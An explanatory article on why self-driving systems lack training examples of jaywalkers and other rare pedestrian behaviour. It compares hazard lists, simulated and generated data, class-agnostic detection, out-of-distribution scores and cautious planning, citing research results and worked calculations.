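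These omissions could matter more than usual because SMIRK has what Borg and colleagues call a safety cage, which rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The cage is meant to stop the vehicle braking for objects such as traffic cones, but it might also reject a real person who looks unlike the eight figures. The researchers treated unnecessary braking as especially hard to control because a driver can't counteract it, whereas an attentive driver can still brake for a pedestrian SMIRK has missed. A vehicle with no driver could hit a person whom the cage rejected because the list included nobody similar.

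### Can a list be long enough?

Critics point out that the combinations multiply faster than anyone can test them. Combining the 768 crossings with PCICF's 104 group patterns would give about 80,000, before adding rain, snow or wheelchairs. One success per cell isn't enough, since a system that fails half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single test. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes about 300 successes in a row per cell. For the 768 crossings alone, that is about 230,000 test runs, which is feasible in simulation but not on a track.

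Safety engineers reply that developers can cover pairs or triples first and then concentrate on the riskiest combinations. Czarnecki favours a "reasonable person" standard, under which an automated vehicle should handle any reasonably foreseeable hazard at least as safely as a skilled and alert human driver. This standard helps developers decide what belongs on the list, but is less useful for deciding what to test first because, as Czarnecki acknowledges, they often have no good figures for how likely or severe a rare hazard is.

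A more serious problem is that people leave even obvious things off lists. Czarnecki's catalogue has entries for pedestrians on stilts and on pogo sticks, but none specifically for an adult who walks calmly across the road mid-block. The closest is "pedestrian in unusual location on road". The catalogue is meant for unusual hazards, and this entry could include jaywalkers, but broad entries make gaps in data harder to find. One recording of a person standing on a motorway would give the entry an example without providing any jaywalkers.

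A cell with plenty of examples doesn't prove that the system can handle the situation. A model might learn a shortcut from those examples, or a later part of the system might mishandle a correct detection, as when a Cruise vehicle detected a toddler-sized dummy and still hit it. Borg and colleagues cite Willers and colleagues, who argued that a model's accuracy figures can't establish that a vehicle is safe. SMIRK's developers set aside separate data for the final check, but those data came from the same simulator as the training data, so they can't show how the system would respond to a real person.

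Supporters of lists accept most of this. Koopman and Fratrik wrote that any such list is unlikely to be complete, and Czarnecki describes the catalogue as open-ended. Their answer is to keep adding entries. When Czarnecki finds a new hazard in a video, it becomes an entry and may also lead to a new guide word or a second look at videos that are already labelled. The EU and UN rules provide for monitoring after deployment, which should reveal unexpected hazards. Engineers can also use the rate of new entries to help estimate how many are still missing.

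Learning from surprises is risky because the first one may injure someone, as it did in Tempe. Dashcams reduce this risk somewhat, because developers can learn from other people's crashes and near misses. Czarnecki cites an estimate that about 30% of vehicles in the United States have a dashcam, far more than in any company's test fleet. But a dashcam clip comes from a single camera and lacks the lidar and radar data that many driving systems use. A clip can give developers enough information to add a behaviour to the list, but they may still have to create the training examples themselves.

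## The case for creating the missing examples

Some dangerous behaviours remain unrecorded even after developers have listed them, because recording them would put people at risk. Developers can push a dummy across a test track, but they can't ethically stage thousands of near-collisions with children, drunk adults and people who turn back halfway. They can create these scenes in a simulator, and the labels are exact because the software placed every person in the scene.

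Researchers have argued for years that the missing examples should be created, and companies now argue the same. For *X-World*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2021) simulated pedestrians who use mobility aids because fleets rarely record them. In the chipmaker NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams*, Ren, Lu and colleagues (2025) write that models trained only on naturally occurring data often struggle with rare events such as sudden crossings. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of virtual miles, which lets engineers prepare it for rare situations before it encounters them on the road.

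### Scripted pedestrians in a game engine

CARLA, an open-source simulator built on a game engine, provides virtual towns, vehicles and human figures, and developers write code for their behaviour. Its built-in pedestrians are of little use for creating the missing examples, because CARLA's route-finding treats roads as obstacles and only 9% of the pedestrians cross the road. Filling a town with them would recreate the coverage gap.

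*ARCANE-PedSynth* describes a program that takes direct control of some of these pedestrians and raises the share who cross to between 40% and 75%. Each pedestrian is always in one of 12 states, including checking traffic, hesitating, jaywalking, running across, pausing in the road and retreating. Five character types set how fast people walk and how long they hesitate. For example, a business person walks at 1.4 to 1.8 metres per second and an older person at 0.6 to 1.0.

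The basic rule lets a pedestrian step out only if

$$\text{TTC} > \tau + \Delta + \frac{w}{s}$$

Here TTC, the time to collision, is the distance to a vehicle divided by its approach speed. The rule uses the smallest value among nearby vehicles. The time needed to cross is the road's width $w$ divided by the walking speed $s$. The margin $\tau$ is 3 to 6 seconds, depending on the character type, and $\Delta$ is a further buffer of 0.5 to 1 second. Someone crossing a 7-metre road at 1.2 m/s, with $\tau$ at 4 seconds and $\Delta$ at 0.75 seconds, would wait for a gap of about 10.6 seconds.

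Pedestrians this careful would produce few near misses, so other rules add risk. After waiting for 6 to 18 seconds, a pedestrian either gives up or crosses suddenly. If a vehicle gets too close to someone already in the road, they stop, and may turn back if they are early in the crossing. The paper adds that, in practice, a pedestrian chosen to cross sets off once the recording vehicle is 10 to 40 metres away, which is less than three seconds away at 50 km/h.

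The program labels every frame with each visible person's state, bounding box, distance from the vehicle and time until they start to cross. It counts a person as crossing only if they are in a crossing state and standing in a driving lane, so someone who has decided to cross but is still on the kerb doesn't count. The virtual vehicle carries a camera, a lidar and an event camera, which records changes in brightness.

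The researchers used the program to make an example dataset of 533 clips, averaging 11 seconds each, in 12 kinds of weather. Of the 3,426 pedestrians in it, 2,143 cross the road. The settings make about a quarter of those who cross jaywalkers, which would be roughly 500 people, compared with 47 mid-block crossings in PIE.

They then trained a crossing predictor on two virtual towns and tested it on a third. It was right 85% of the time, compared with about 60% for always answering "crossing". They did not test it on real footage, and they say the result doesn't prove it would work there.

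In *HABIT*, Ramesh, Azer and Flohr (2025) replaced written rules with recorded human movement. They started with about 30,000 recordings of everyday activities, mostly from motion capture, which tracks the positions of a person's joints. They kept 4,730 that could plausibly happen in traffic, reconstructed each person's path, and transferred the movements to CARLA's figures.

They used these figures to test three end-to-end driving systems. One, InterFuser, had no collisions on CARLA's standard test but 5.24 per kilometre on HABIT. A third of its braking was unnecessary, for people who did not cross. When every pedestrian came from the left, its collision rate rose to 8.35 per kilometre, and it kept predicting that they would move from right to left. The researchers blame this on an imbalance in its training data, so simulated data evidently have coverage gaps too.

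These rates are weak evidence about real streets. HABIT's pedestrians start to cross as the vehicle approaches, and the simulator lets them walk into moving cars, whereas many real people would stop. HABIT is also a test, so it doesn't show that training on its movements would fix the failures it exposes.

### Editing real recordings

Developers can instead start with a real recording and add a person or change what someone does. They need the camera's position and the shape of the scene, so that the new figure is the right size and disappears behind the right objects. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes adding virtual pedestrians to real street images and training a network to match the lighting. Everything except the added person is real, which should leave fewer differences for a detector to exploit.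 But the network sometimes introduced errors into the images.

Dashcam footage rarely comes with the measurements needed to simulate it. Ghosh and colleagues recover them in *Dash2Sim* by matching the video to nearby Google Street View images, whose locations are known. This determines the scale of the scene and the path of the car. Their software then tracks the objects in the video, places them in three dimensions, and loads everything into a simulator with a map from OpenStreetMap. The simulation is closed-loop, meaning the vehicle's actions change what happens next.

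The researchers converted 4,375 videos of road works into 4,244 scenes in 17 cities. They checked each scene by replaying the original driver's route in the simulator. The drivers had all finished their trips without incident, so a low score suggested a mistake in the reconstruction. Just over half of the scenes, 2,201, passed.

This check would be less useful for jaywalkers. If a driver really came close to hitting someone, an accurate reconstruction could get a low score and be discarded. A collection of near misses would need a different test.

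### Generating sensor data from a prompt

A world model is a network that has learned from video how scenes change and can generate video of scenes that were never recorded. Ren and colleagues give theirs a written description and a simple animation showing the road layout and a box for each road user. The model turns these into realistic camera footage, and a related model generates lidar data. They made seven versions of one real clip, including a foggy one and a snowy one. The original labels still applied because everything was in the same place as in the real clip.

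The instructions were to change the weather or time of day in each description and keep the actions the same, so the seven versions contain no new behaviour. To generate a jaywalker, someone would have to draw the jaywalker's boxes or take them from a traffic simulator.

Waymo's world model generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can control it by changing how the vehicle drives, by rearranging the road and the behaviour of other road users, or by typing a request. They can also give it an ordinary dashcam video and get back what a Waymo vehicle's sensors would have recorded. The model builds on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos, so it can depict things Waymo's vehicles have never encountered. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a tornado and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex.

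Most of these are unfamiliar objects or weather rather than unfamiliar behaviour. The layout control could in principle produce any crossing an engineer describes, but Waymo has published no measurement of how much the simulated scenes improve its driving.

### Searching for the path that causes a crash

Adversarial search tests a driving system against a simulated pedestrian. A program runs the scenario, changes the pedestrian's timing or path, and uses a measure of danger to keep the changes that bring the vehicle closer to a crash. Adaptive stress testing, from 2018, rewarded a learning program for finding likely sequences of events that ended in a collision. Dense reinforcement learning, from 2023, trained on only the dangerous moments of simulated driving, so that uneventful ones did not dominate the training data.

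An unrestricted search will find pedestrians whom nobody could avoid, such as one who leaps in front of the car at the last instant. *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model* (2026) tries to prevent this by searching only encounters with simulated pedestrians who behave like humans. It looks for the vehicle arrival time that leaves the shortest time between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it, and keeps cases where this gap is under 1.5 seconds. The researchers used these cases to tune the vehicle's braking distance. For comparison, they also tuned it against a rule-based jaywalker who could dash, freeze or turn back in ways that were physically possible but not necessarily plausible.

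Some evidence suggests that such scenarios are hard for real vehicles. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes recreating one on a closed road, with a pedestrian suddenly emerging from behind an obstacle. The unnamed test vehicle failed to react in time in 11 of 15 runs. This failure rate is alarming, but any sensible list of scenarios would include a hidden pedestrian, so the test doesn't show that the search found something engineers would have missed.

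### Training with and without synthetic examples

The main test of created examples is whether they help with real ones. Riaz, Wielgosz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Synthetic Data Generation Framework, Dataset, and Efficient Deep Model*, using an earlier version of the ARCANE dataset with 947 clips of single pedestrians filmed from a stationary vehicle. *WorkIng* (2026) reports a similar comparison for planning a path through highway work zones. The table compares these results with one from Ren and colleagues. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real items the model finds, and a perfect score is 1.

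| Test on real recordings | Measure | Real training data only | Synthetic only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing prediction, JAAD (Riaz and colleagues) | Accuracy | 80.3% | 78.6% | 86.2% |
| Crossing prediction, PIE (Riaz and colleagues) | Accuracy | 68.1% | 62.7% | 70.5% |
| Work zones by day, one planner (*WorkIng*) | Collision rate | 2.14% | 5.5–7% (all planners) | 1.17% |
| Lane detection in fog (Ren and colleagues) | F1 score | 0.524 | Not reported | 0.572 |

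Adding synthetic data to real data helped in every row. In *WorkIng*, it cut collision rates by 18% to 45% for both planners, although those rates came from comparing planned paths with recordings, not from a vehicle driving itself.

Synthetic data alone did badly. By the label counts that Riaz and colleagues give, always choosing the more common answer would have been right about 80% of the time on JAAD and 63% on PIE, so the predictor trained only on simulated clips did no better than that. The researchers prefer to compare F1 scores, on which synthetic training beat real training on PIE by 74.0 to 69.8 out of 100. But always answering "crossing" would have scored about 77, and only the combination of PIE and synthetic clips beat it, with 79.1. (Crossing is the more common label in their counts, unlike in the standard JAAD test.)

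Generated clips tend to help less as real data accumulate. In Ren and colleagues' tests, adding them to 2,000 real clips raised the F1 score in fog by 9.4%, while adding them to 20,000 raised it by 2.4%. They attribute the smaller gain to saturation and think more varied prompts could increase it. For a behaviour that remains rare in even the largest collection, the result from the smaller dataset may be a better guide to how much generated clips would help.

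Synthetic data also seems to help scarce categories most. *SynthDrive* (2025) reports that adding 20% synthetic data improved object detection on nuScenes by 2.1% overall and by 4.0% for motorcycles, which have few real examples.

All of these experiments began with some real examples of the thing being tested. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) comes closer to starting with none, though in aviation. Real images of runways at night were lacking, and a detector trained only on simulated images did far better at night than one trained only on real images. In daylight, where real images were available, the best results needed both kinds. Synthetic data may therefore be most valuable when there are no real examples. But a runway at night is a familiar, stationary object that only looks different, so the result may not extend to missing behaviours.

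The most relevant results on behaviour come from pavement robots. *SidewalkBench* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment in which a robot performed better in both simulation and the real world after extra training on simulated people who crossed its path or gestured at it.

A more direct experiment would remove every mid-block crossing from a real training set, add simulated ones, and test the model on real mid-block crossings. PIE's 47 would make a small but usable test set, since none would be needed for training. If the model did much better than one trained without the simulated crossings, that would be strong evidence that developers can fill this gap without waiting for recordings.

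### Do simulated people look and move like real ones?

Differences between simulated and real data, known as the domain gap, explain much of the failure of synthetic-only training. The gap varies by sensor. According to *Synth It Like KITTI* (2025), earlier lidar detectors trained only on synthetic data did far worse on real data, and further training on real data made them no better than detectors that had never used synthetic data. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) found a larger gap for detecting objects in three dimensions than in flat images.

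Training on perfect data can make a predictor perform worse on real footage. Riaz and colleagues' predictor uses the positions of a person's joints, which CARLA can provide exactly. When they trained it on those exact positions, its F1 score on real footage was about 10 points lower on JAAD and 6 lower on PIE than when they trained it on positions that ordinary software had estimated from the simulated images. The estimates contained the sort of errors that occur in real use.

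Synthetic pedestrians' movement is harder to get right than their appearance. *ARCANE-PedSynth* acknowledges that its pedestrians don't negotiate with drivers by eye contact or follow local customs. They also start crossing when the car is close, unlike the people in JAAD who crossed without looking. A predictor trained on the synthetic clips might learn that an approaching car makes people step into the road.

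One response is to let simulated pedestrians learn how to cross. *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) describes a pedestrian trained by trial and error in the CARLA simulator, with cars that don't reliably give way. Developers can then give it any start and destination. But it was trained at crosswalks, so its mid-block behaviour is an extrapolation, much like a driving system's response to jaywalkers when its training data contained none.

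Another response is to record real people in virtual reality, as Mukoya and colleagues did for *JaywalkerVR*. This is slower than running a script, but researchers don't have to guess how people would behave.

Learning in simulation can transfer to the road. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes software that was trained in a simulator built from real driving and now supports a driver-assistance product. However, the work covers only steering and contains little about rare pedestrians.

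### A generator can inherit the gap

A world model trained on a fleet's recordings may be unable to generate what the fleet never recorded. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested two models, Vista and GEM, on 100 scenes from real crash videos. Each model received one frame from half a second before the impact, along with the path the car actually took, and generated a video of what would happen next. Vista's videos showed a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM's in 12%. In one of Vista's videos, a van on a collision course disappeared.

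The researchers attribute this to driving datasets in which almost every dangerous moment ends safely. They trained a new model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of real crashes, and its videos showed the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also produced false collisions in 8% of ordinary clips from the same crash dataset, compared with 2% for Vista and GEM. The new model differs from them in ways other than its training data, so the crash videos may not explain the whole improvement.

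The difference affected decisions about pedestrians. In six trials, the researchers drove a van towards a dummy crossing the road and had each model compare braking with driving on. While the dummy was crossing, the new model favoured braking at all 30 decision points, and Vista at only 9. Before the dummy moved, the new model wrongly favoured braking at 3 of 30 points. A human drove the van throughout, and decisions from the same trial are not independent tests, but the gap is large.

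This remedy depended on more dashcam recordings of crashes. *ReSim* (2025) instead adds simulated driving with random steering and speeds, so that its world model has examples of bad driving and its consequences. Engineers can also specify a behaviour instead of relying on the model to predict it. Given boxes for a pedestrian on a collision course, the crash-video model generated the requested movement fairly well, but the pedestrian moved only about 84% as far sideways as the boxes did. Generated footage therefore lacks the exact labels that a game engine provides, and such a small error could matter when a person is about to enter the vehicle's lane.

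### Behaviours that nobody requests

Someone still has to think of a behaviour before scripting it, drawing its boxes or describing it in a prompt. Adversarial search weakens this objection because it can find combinations of timing and speed that no engineer listed. But engineers choose what the search can vary. If it can change only how a walking person moves, it will never produce someone pushing a bicycle. Even HABIT's collection went through a filter for words related to walking and movement, which removed any recording described in other terms before a person looked at it.

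The best reply is that one real example, from any source, may be enough. A fleet might need years to record a hundred people doing the same strange thing, while a simulator can vary a single case by speed, clothing, light and position. The example need not come from a developer's own vehicles, since Waymo can convert dashcam videos into simulations and HABIT's software can extract a person's movements from online video. But Ramesh and colleagues use videos from fixed cameras, and they say extracting accurate movements from a moving camera is still difficult.

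## The case for vehicles that do not need an example

Some engineers doubt that developers will ever record, list or simulate every behaviour, so they argue that the vehicle must be safe around people doing things it has no example of. One way to attempt this is to make the vehicle avoid anything solid, whether or not it can identify the object. Another is to start from a model already trained on huge amounts of text, images and video from the internet. Jaywalking probably appears many times in that material, in news stories, traffic laws and dashcam clips, even if the driving recordings used to finish the model's training contain none.

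### Finding objects without naming them

Class-agnostic detection finds things that occupy space without identifying them. Lidar suits this well, because a laser pulse bounces off a person pushing a bicycle much as it does off a car. Software often stores the results in an occupancy grid, which divides the area around the vehicle into small cells. When a pulse comes back, the software marks the cells the pulse passed through as probably empty and the cell where it bounced as probably occupied. The cells behind that one stay unknown.

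A few returns are enough to show that a cell is very probably occupied. If the odds start even and each return from the cell multiplies them by four, two returns raise them to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The software then groups neighbouring occupied cells and follows each group from one sweep to the next. None of these steps needs a labelled example of the object.

Empty and unknown cells are useful too. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University (2020) significantly improved detection by using empty space as evidence, in addition to matching lidar points to a library of known shapes. A planner can treat the unknown cells behind a parked van as a place a child might emerge from.

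Cameras don't measure distance directly, so a vehicle without lidar has to learn from examples which parts of an image show occupied space. It can then miss kinds of objects that the examples don't include. *LOC* (2025) criticises most work on the problem for assuming that a class-agnostic network will find every object, even though no training set covers every kind.

The self-driving truck company Aurora has used this approach for years. Aurora (2021) described a system that first matches as many sensor measurements as it can to known road users, scenery, exhaust fumes or sensor errors. It tags whatever is left as generic objects, tracks the ones that move and predicts their paths. In one clip, a box falls out of a pickup truck and the Aurora vehicle stops without classifying the box.

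Aurora calls the current version of this component the Remainder Explainer. *Seeing with superhuman clarity* (Aurora, 2026) argues that no training set, however large, can capture every object on the road. Near El Paso, the component detected a burnt trailer that partly blocked the lane and was unlike anything in its training data, and the truck drove around it. Aurora chose this example itself and gives no figure for how often the component misses something.

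A truck travelling at 65 mph shouldn't swerve for every object it can't identify, since some are harmless, such as plastic bags. So the component gives each object an avoidance score based on its size, likely material and movement. But the score comes from a model that Aurora trained, and that model can also have coverage gaps. The component could detect an unfamiliar object correctly and still score it as harmless.

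The robotaxi company Zoox uses a second system to check the path planned by its main system. CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), which reprints the company's account, describes a collision checker that uses its own perception and algorithms to judge whether the path is safe. The checker can veto the path, according to The Next Web (2026). A Zoox job advertisement, *Senior/Staff Software Engineer*, says the checker looks for obstacles along the intended path using both geometric algorithms and deep learning.

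If the main system missed one dangerous obstacle in 1,000, the checker missed one in 100, and their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only one in 100,000. Their mistakes can't be entirely unrelated, because both systems use sensors on the same vehicle. A van that hides a pedestrian from one system will usually hide them from the other.

### Predicting movement without a class

Once the software has tracked an object for a moment, it can predict the object's path without knowing what the object is. The simplest way is to assume that the object will keep moving at the same velocity. This would probably have been enough in Tempe, where Elaine Herzberg crossed the road at a steady walking pace.

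Aurora's lidar also measures velocity directly, using the Doppler effect (the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something moving). This helps a truck detect stopped traffic early, but it helps less with someone crossing the road, because the lidar measures only movement towards or away from the sensor. If a person 50 metres ahead and 5 metres to the side walks straight across at 1.6 metres per second, the lidar measures only about 0.16 metres per second, so the software still has to compare the person's positions over time.

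Velocity says nothing about what a stationary person will do next. A more cautious planner can work out everywhere the person could reach. Someone whose top speed is $v_{\max}$ can be anywhere within a distance

$$r = v_{\max}\, t$$

after $t$ seconds. Suppose a person stands 2 metres from the vehicle's path and could run at 3 metres per second. They could be in the path in 0.67 seconds. To be sure of standing still by then, a vehicle that brakes at 7 m/s² could travel at no more than 17 km/h, even if it started braking the instant they moved. If the planner assumes that people walk, at 1.4 metres per second, the limit rises to 36 km/h.

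A city vehicle could not keep to the lower limit beside every busy pavement, so the planner has to predict who is likely to step out, which again requires examples. A letterbox and a child at the kerb both occupy space and have zero velocity, but a good driver slows down only for the child. Class-agnostic detection therefore works much better for people already in the road than for people about to enter it.

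### Scoring the unfamiliar

A vehicle can also try to recognise when its own classifier is out of its depth. An out-of-distribution (OOD) score is a number meant to be high when an input is unlike the training data. One of the oldest uses the classifier's confidence. If the network gives class $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{OOD score} = 1 - \max_i p_i$$

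where $p_i$ is the probability it assigns to that class.

Suppose a clear view of a pedestrian gets raw scores of 1 for vehicle, 5 for pedestrian and 2 for bicycle. The probability of "pedestrian" is 0.94, so the OOD score is 0.06. A person pushing a bicycle might get scores of 1, 2 and 2.2. The highest probability is then 0.47, for "bicycle", so the OOD score is 0.53. A vehicle that treats anything above 0.3 as unfamiliar would flag only the second person.

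A well-known flaw of this score is that it can be just as low for an object that resembles none of the classes. Such an object might get raw scores of −4, 0 and −3. Each is 5 lower than for the clear pedestrian, but the probabilities are the same, so the OOD score is again 0.06. Using the highest raw score instead would separate the two, since it is 5 for the pedestrian and 0 for the unfamiliar object. *DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) compared both methods and three others on several lidar networks and found that none was best for every network.

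Another approach is to learn what normal scenes look like and flag whatever is improbable. In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) estimate how likely each part of an image would be if it belonged to one of the known classes, then average the estimates over whole objects. The method takes 7.7 seconds per image. A car at 50 km/h travels 107 metres in that time, so this version is more useful for searching recordings than for driving.

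Researchers test such methods on anomaly benchmarks, sets of scenes containing objects absent from the training data. Early camera benchmarks included Lost and Found (2016) and CODA (2022), and many were small. According to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025), RoadAnomaly has only 60 images, of things like lost tyres, stones, animals and strange vehicles, and the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 110.

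The best methods, including *LARAD* (2026), have nearly solved that track. Results on newer and larger benchmarks are much worse. Lidar benchmarks are also difficult, although *ReinSeg* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) recently improved results on one of them, STU, by combining lidar with eight cameras. In the table below, average precision measures how well a method ranks unfamiliar points or pixels above normal ones, and 100% is perfect. The last column gives the share of normal points or pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

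| Benchmark | Sensors used | Result from | Average precision | Normal points flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomaly track | Camera | *LARAD* | 96.6% | 2.5% |
| ISSU, road anomalies, after training on a different dataset | Camera | Delić and colleagues | 29–32% | 17–20% |
| STU | Lidar and cameras | Zhang and colleagues | 35.7% | 10.6% |
| DriveOSS, method with fewest false alarms | Lidar | Yan and colleagues | 4.4% | 32.7% |
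| DriveOSS, method with highest precision | Lidar | Yan and colleagues | 12.6% | 100% |

The last row shows why one number isn't enough. That method ranks some unfamiliar objects very high but others so low that catching 95% of the unfamiliar points means flagging everything.

DriveOSS is probably closer to real driving than the older collections, because it includes night, rain and snow. But its unfamiliar objects are things such as boxes, ladders and shopping carts. The benchmark counts people as a known class whatever they are doing, so a high score wouldn't show that a method can recognise unfamiliar behaviour.

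### Why most alarms are false

A detector of unfamiliar things produces mostly false alarms if unfamiliar things are rare, even when the detector is quite accurate. Let $\pi$ be the share of points that really are unfamiliar, $r$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of normal points that it wrongly flags. The probability that a flagged point is really unfamiliar is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

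The STU test contains about 193.9 million lidar points, of which 87,499, or about one in 2,200, belong to unfamiliar objects. At the threshold that catches 95% of these, Zhang, Wang and Zuo's method flags about 83,000 unfamiliar points along with 20.55 million normal ones, so only one flagged point in 248 is unfamiliar. For LIDO, the earlier method they improved on, it was one in 814.

A vehicle wouldn't brake for a single flagged point. It could wait for a cluster of them that persists over several sweeps. It could also ignore flagged points flat on the road, since road surface accounts for 97% of the false ones, but it might then miss a person lying there.

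The same arithmetic applies to pedestrians. Suppose one pedestrian in 10,000 does something missing from the training data, and a detector catches 95% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 10,000 pedestrians, it raises about 100 false alarms and at most one correct alarm. The developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1% to about 0.01% for even half the alarms to be correct.

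Requiring an alarm to persist over time greatly reduces false alarms. *LSRE* (2025) reports a test on 30 minutes of uneventful simulated driving, in which this kind of filter cut false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds in total. Waiting for confirmation also delays the vehicle's response, and it may have very little time to respond when someone steps into the road.

*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) measures the trade-off between detections and false alarms for a related kind of monitor, which estimates whether the vehicle's planned path will lead to a collision. With one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected between 34% and 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. With one every 30 seconds, it detected between 71% and 84%. Even at the lower rate, a robotaxi driving ten hours a day would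 have 300 false alarms daily. The researchers couldn't measure detection at a more practical rate, such as one false alarm per hour, because they had only 50 minutes of test driving.

### Ordinary people in unusual places

OOD scores have a more basic problem with jaywalkers. The clear pedestrian in the example above had an OOD score of 0.06. If the classifier looks only at the person, it will give the same score whether they are on a crosswalk or in the middle of a motorway. (A classifier that relies on crosswalk stripes might give the jaywalker a higher score, so its flaw would accidentally help here.)

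*Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) distinguishes point, collective and contextual anomalies. A point anomaly is strange by itself, like a sofa in the road. A collective anomaly is a strange sequence of ordinary moments, and a contextual anomaly is an ordinary thing in the wrong setting. Jaywalking can be a collective or contextual anomaly, but most road benchmarks test for point anomalies.

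Software can score how unusual a person's motion is by comparing where they are with where it predicted they would be. Suppose it predicts that someone at the kerb will stay put, and its predictions for stationary people are typically off by 0.2 metres. If the person sets off at 1.4 metres per second, they will be 0.7 metres from the predicted position after half a second, or 3.5 times the typical error. That is a clear signal, but it comes only after the person has moved, when an ordinary tracker has already measured their velocity and can predict the crossing without it.

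*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (2026) looks for unusual sequences instead of unusual images. It converts driving data recorded over time into embeddings and applies a standard outlier detector to them. It catches 23.4% of anomalies when the threshold wrongly flags 1% of normal sequences, and 52.9% when it wrongly flags 5%. Those rates would be far too low for deciding when to brake, but they may be good enough for deciding which recordings a fleet should keep, because another vehicle will probably meet a similar event later.

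Surveillance researchers have worked on unusual behaviour for longer, with the advantage of fixed cameras. Their results show the risk of testing only on familiar data. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) trained detectors on one set of surveillance videos and tested them on others. At the threshold that caught 90% of the unusual frames, the typical detector raised 32,456 false alarms per hour of video, which contains 36,000 frames. Flagging 90% of frames at random would produce about 32,400. The detectors used general-purpose image features, so methods designed for the task might do better.

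### Slowing down and staying away

The harm a false alarm does depends on how the vehicle responds. Aurora gives the example of a truck that mistakes a cloud of exhaust for an obstacle and suddenly stops. Uber feared such mistakes enough to suppress braking for one second in an emergency. Slowing slightly is much less disruptive and can still help a good deal. For a vehicle braking at 7 m/s², slowing from 50 to 40 km/h beforehand shortens the stopping distance from 14 metres to 9.

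A planner can weigh these consequences explicitly. Suppose a collision is 10,000 times as bad as slowing down a little, and 100 times as bad as braking hard, which might cause a rear-end crash. If either response would prevent the collision, slowing down is worthwhile whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.01%, and braking hard whenever it is above 1%. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians, about 0.9% of alarms were real. Even if every real alarm would otherwise end in a collision, braking hard wouldn't quite be justified, but slowing down clearly would be. A vehicle that passed 500 pedestrians an hour would slow down unnecessarily about five times an hour.

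This is a simple form of uncertainty-aware planning, which accounts for several possibilities instead of only the most likely one. In Tempe, a planner that gave even a modest probability to "person walking across", whatever the current classification, would have had a reason to slow down several seconds earlier. But the method still needs sensible probabilities, and a model that has never trained on a jaywalker may not supply them.

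Aurora's trucks already respond to poor visibility in stages. When dust or fog shortens the sensors' range, the truck slows enough to stop within that range. If conditions get bad enough, it leaves the highway or pulls onto the shoulder. Visibility is easier to handle than strange behaviour because the vehicle can measure it.

The simplest form of caution is to restrict the operational design domain (ODD) so that the vehicle never drives where its developers lack data. Aurora says it had to validate its trucks in dust storms before it could open its driverless route from Fort Worth to El Paso. Restricting the ODD doesn't depend on an alarm in the vehicle, because people decide in advance, with time to examine the data. They can lift the restriction once they have more data.

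Restricting when and where vehicles operate works best for conditions that a company can forecast or map, such as snow or a particular motorway. Jaywalking is harder to exclude because it can happen on almost any street with people on it. A company could keep its vehicles off fast roads with busy pavements, or limit them to 30 km/h there, but it couldn't run a city service if it excluded every street where someone might cross. A restriction can also preserve the gap in the training data, since driverless vehicles will record nothing in the places they avoid. The company would have to send human drivers there to collect examples.

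### Borrowing knowledge from the internet

Vision-language models get most of their training images and text from sources unrelated to vehicle development. To adapt such a model for driving, developers can use an image encoder to convert camera views into lists of numbers that a language model can process alongside words, then train the combined model further on driving recordings. The model produces a path for the vehicle either by writing it as text or by passing its internal state to a separate network called a trajectory decoder.

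Ideally, the model will connect what it learned from the two kinds of data. Its general training may have taught it that a person staring at a phone between two parked cars could walk into the road. Its driving data may have taught it to slow down for people about to cross at crosswalks. If it represents both situations similarly, it could slow down for the person with the phone without having an example of that situation.

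Waymo has explored this with EMMA, which is built on Google's Gemini models. Xu and colleagues describe EMMA as handling planning, object detection and road understanding in a single language-based system, and they see promise in language models' knowledge of the world. But the leading entries in Waymo's public challenge on rare situations used various designs, some without a language model, so using one wasn't a decisive advantage in 2025.

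Knowledge from general models can also reach a driving model through labels. For nuReasoning, Huang and colleagues had Gemini explain a vehicle's decisions and judge whether alternative actions would have been safe. Human experts checked the results and, before any corrections, agreed with 85% of the explanations and 76% of the judgements. Training on this material improved a driving model's planning even when the researchers stopped it from writing out its reasoning during the test. This suggests that the explanations changed how the model represented a scene.

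NVIDIA's Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before they produce a path. In principle, engineers can read this reasoning to check whether the model detected a pedestrian and how it planned to respond, but this is useful only if the path follows from the written reasoning.

### Do the models do what they write?

*Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş et al., 2026) tests this on a new dataset, KITScenes LongTail. Wagner, Taş and colleagues recorded its 1,000 nine-second scenarios over two years in and around Karlsruhe, Heidelberg, Mannheim and the Black Forest. They chose mainly situations that are scarce in standard datasets, such as road closures, accidents, construction zones, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

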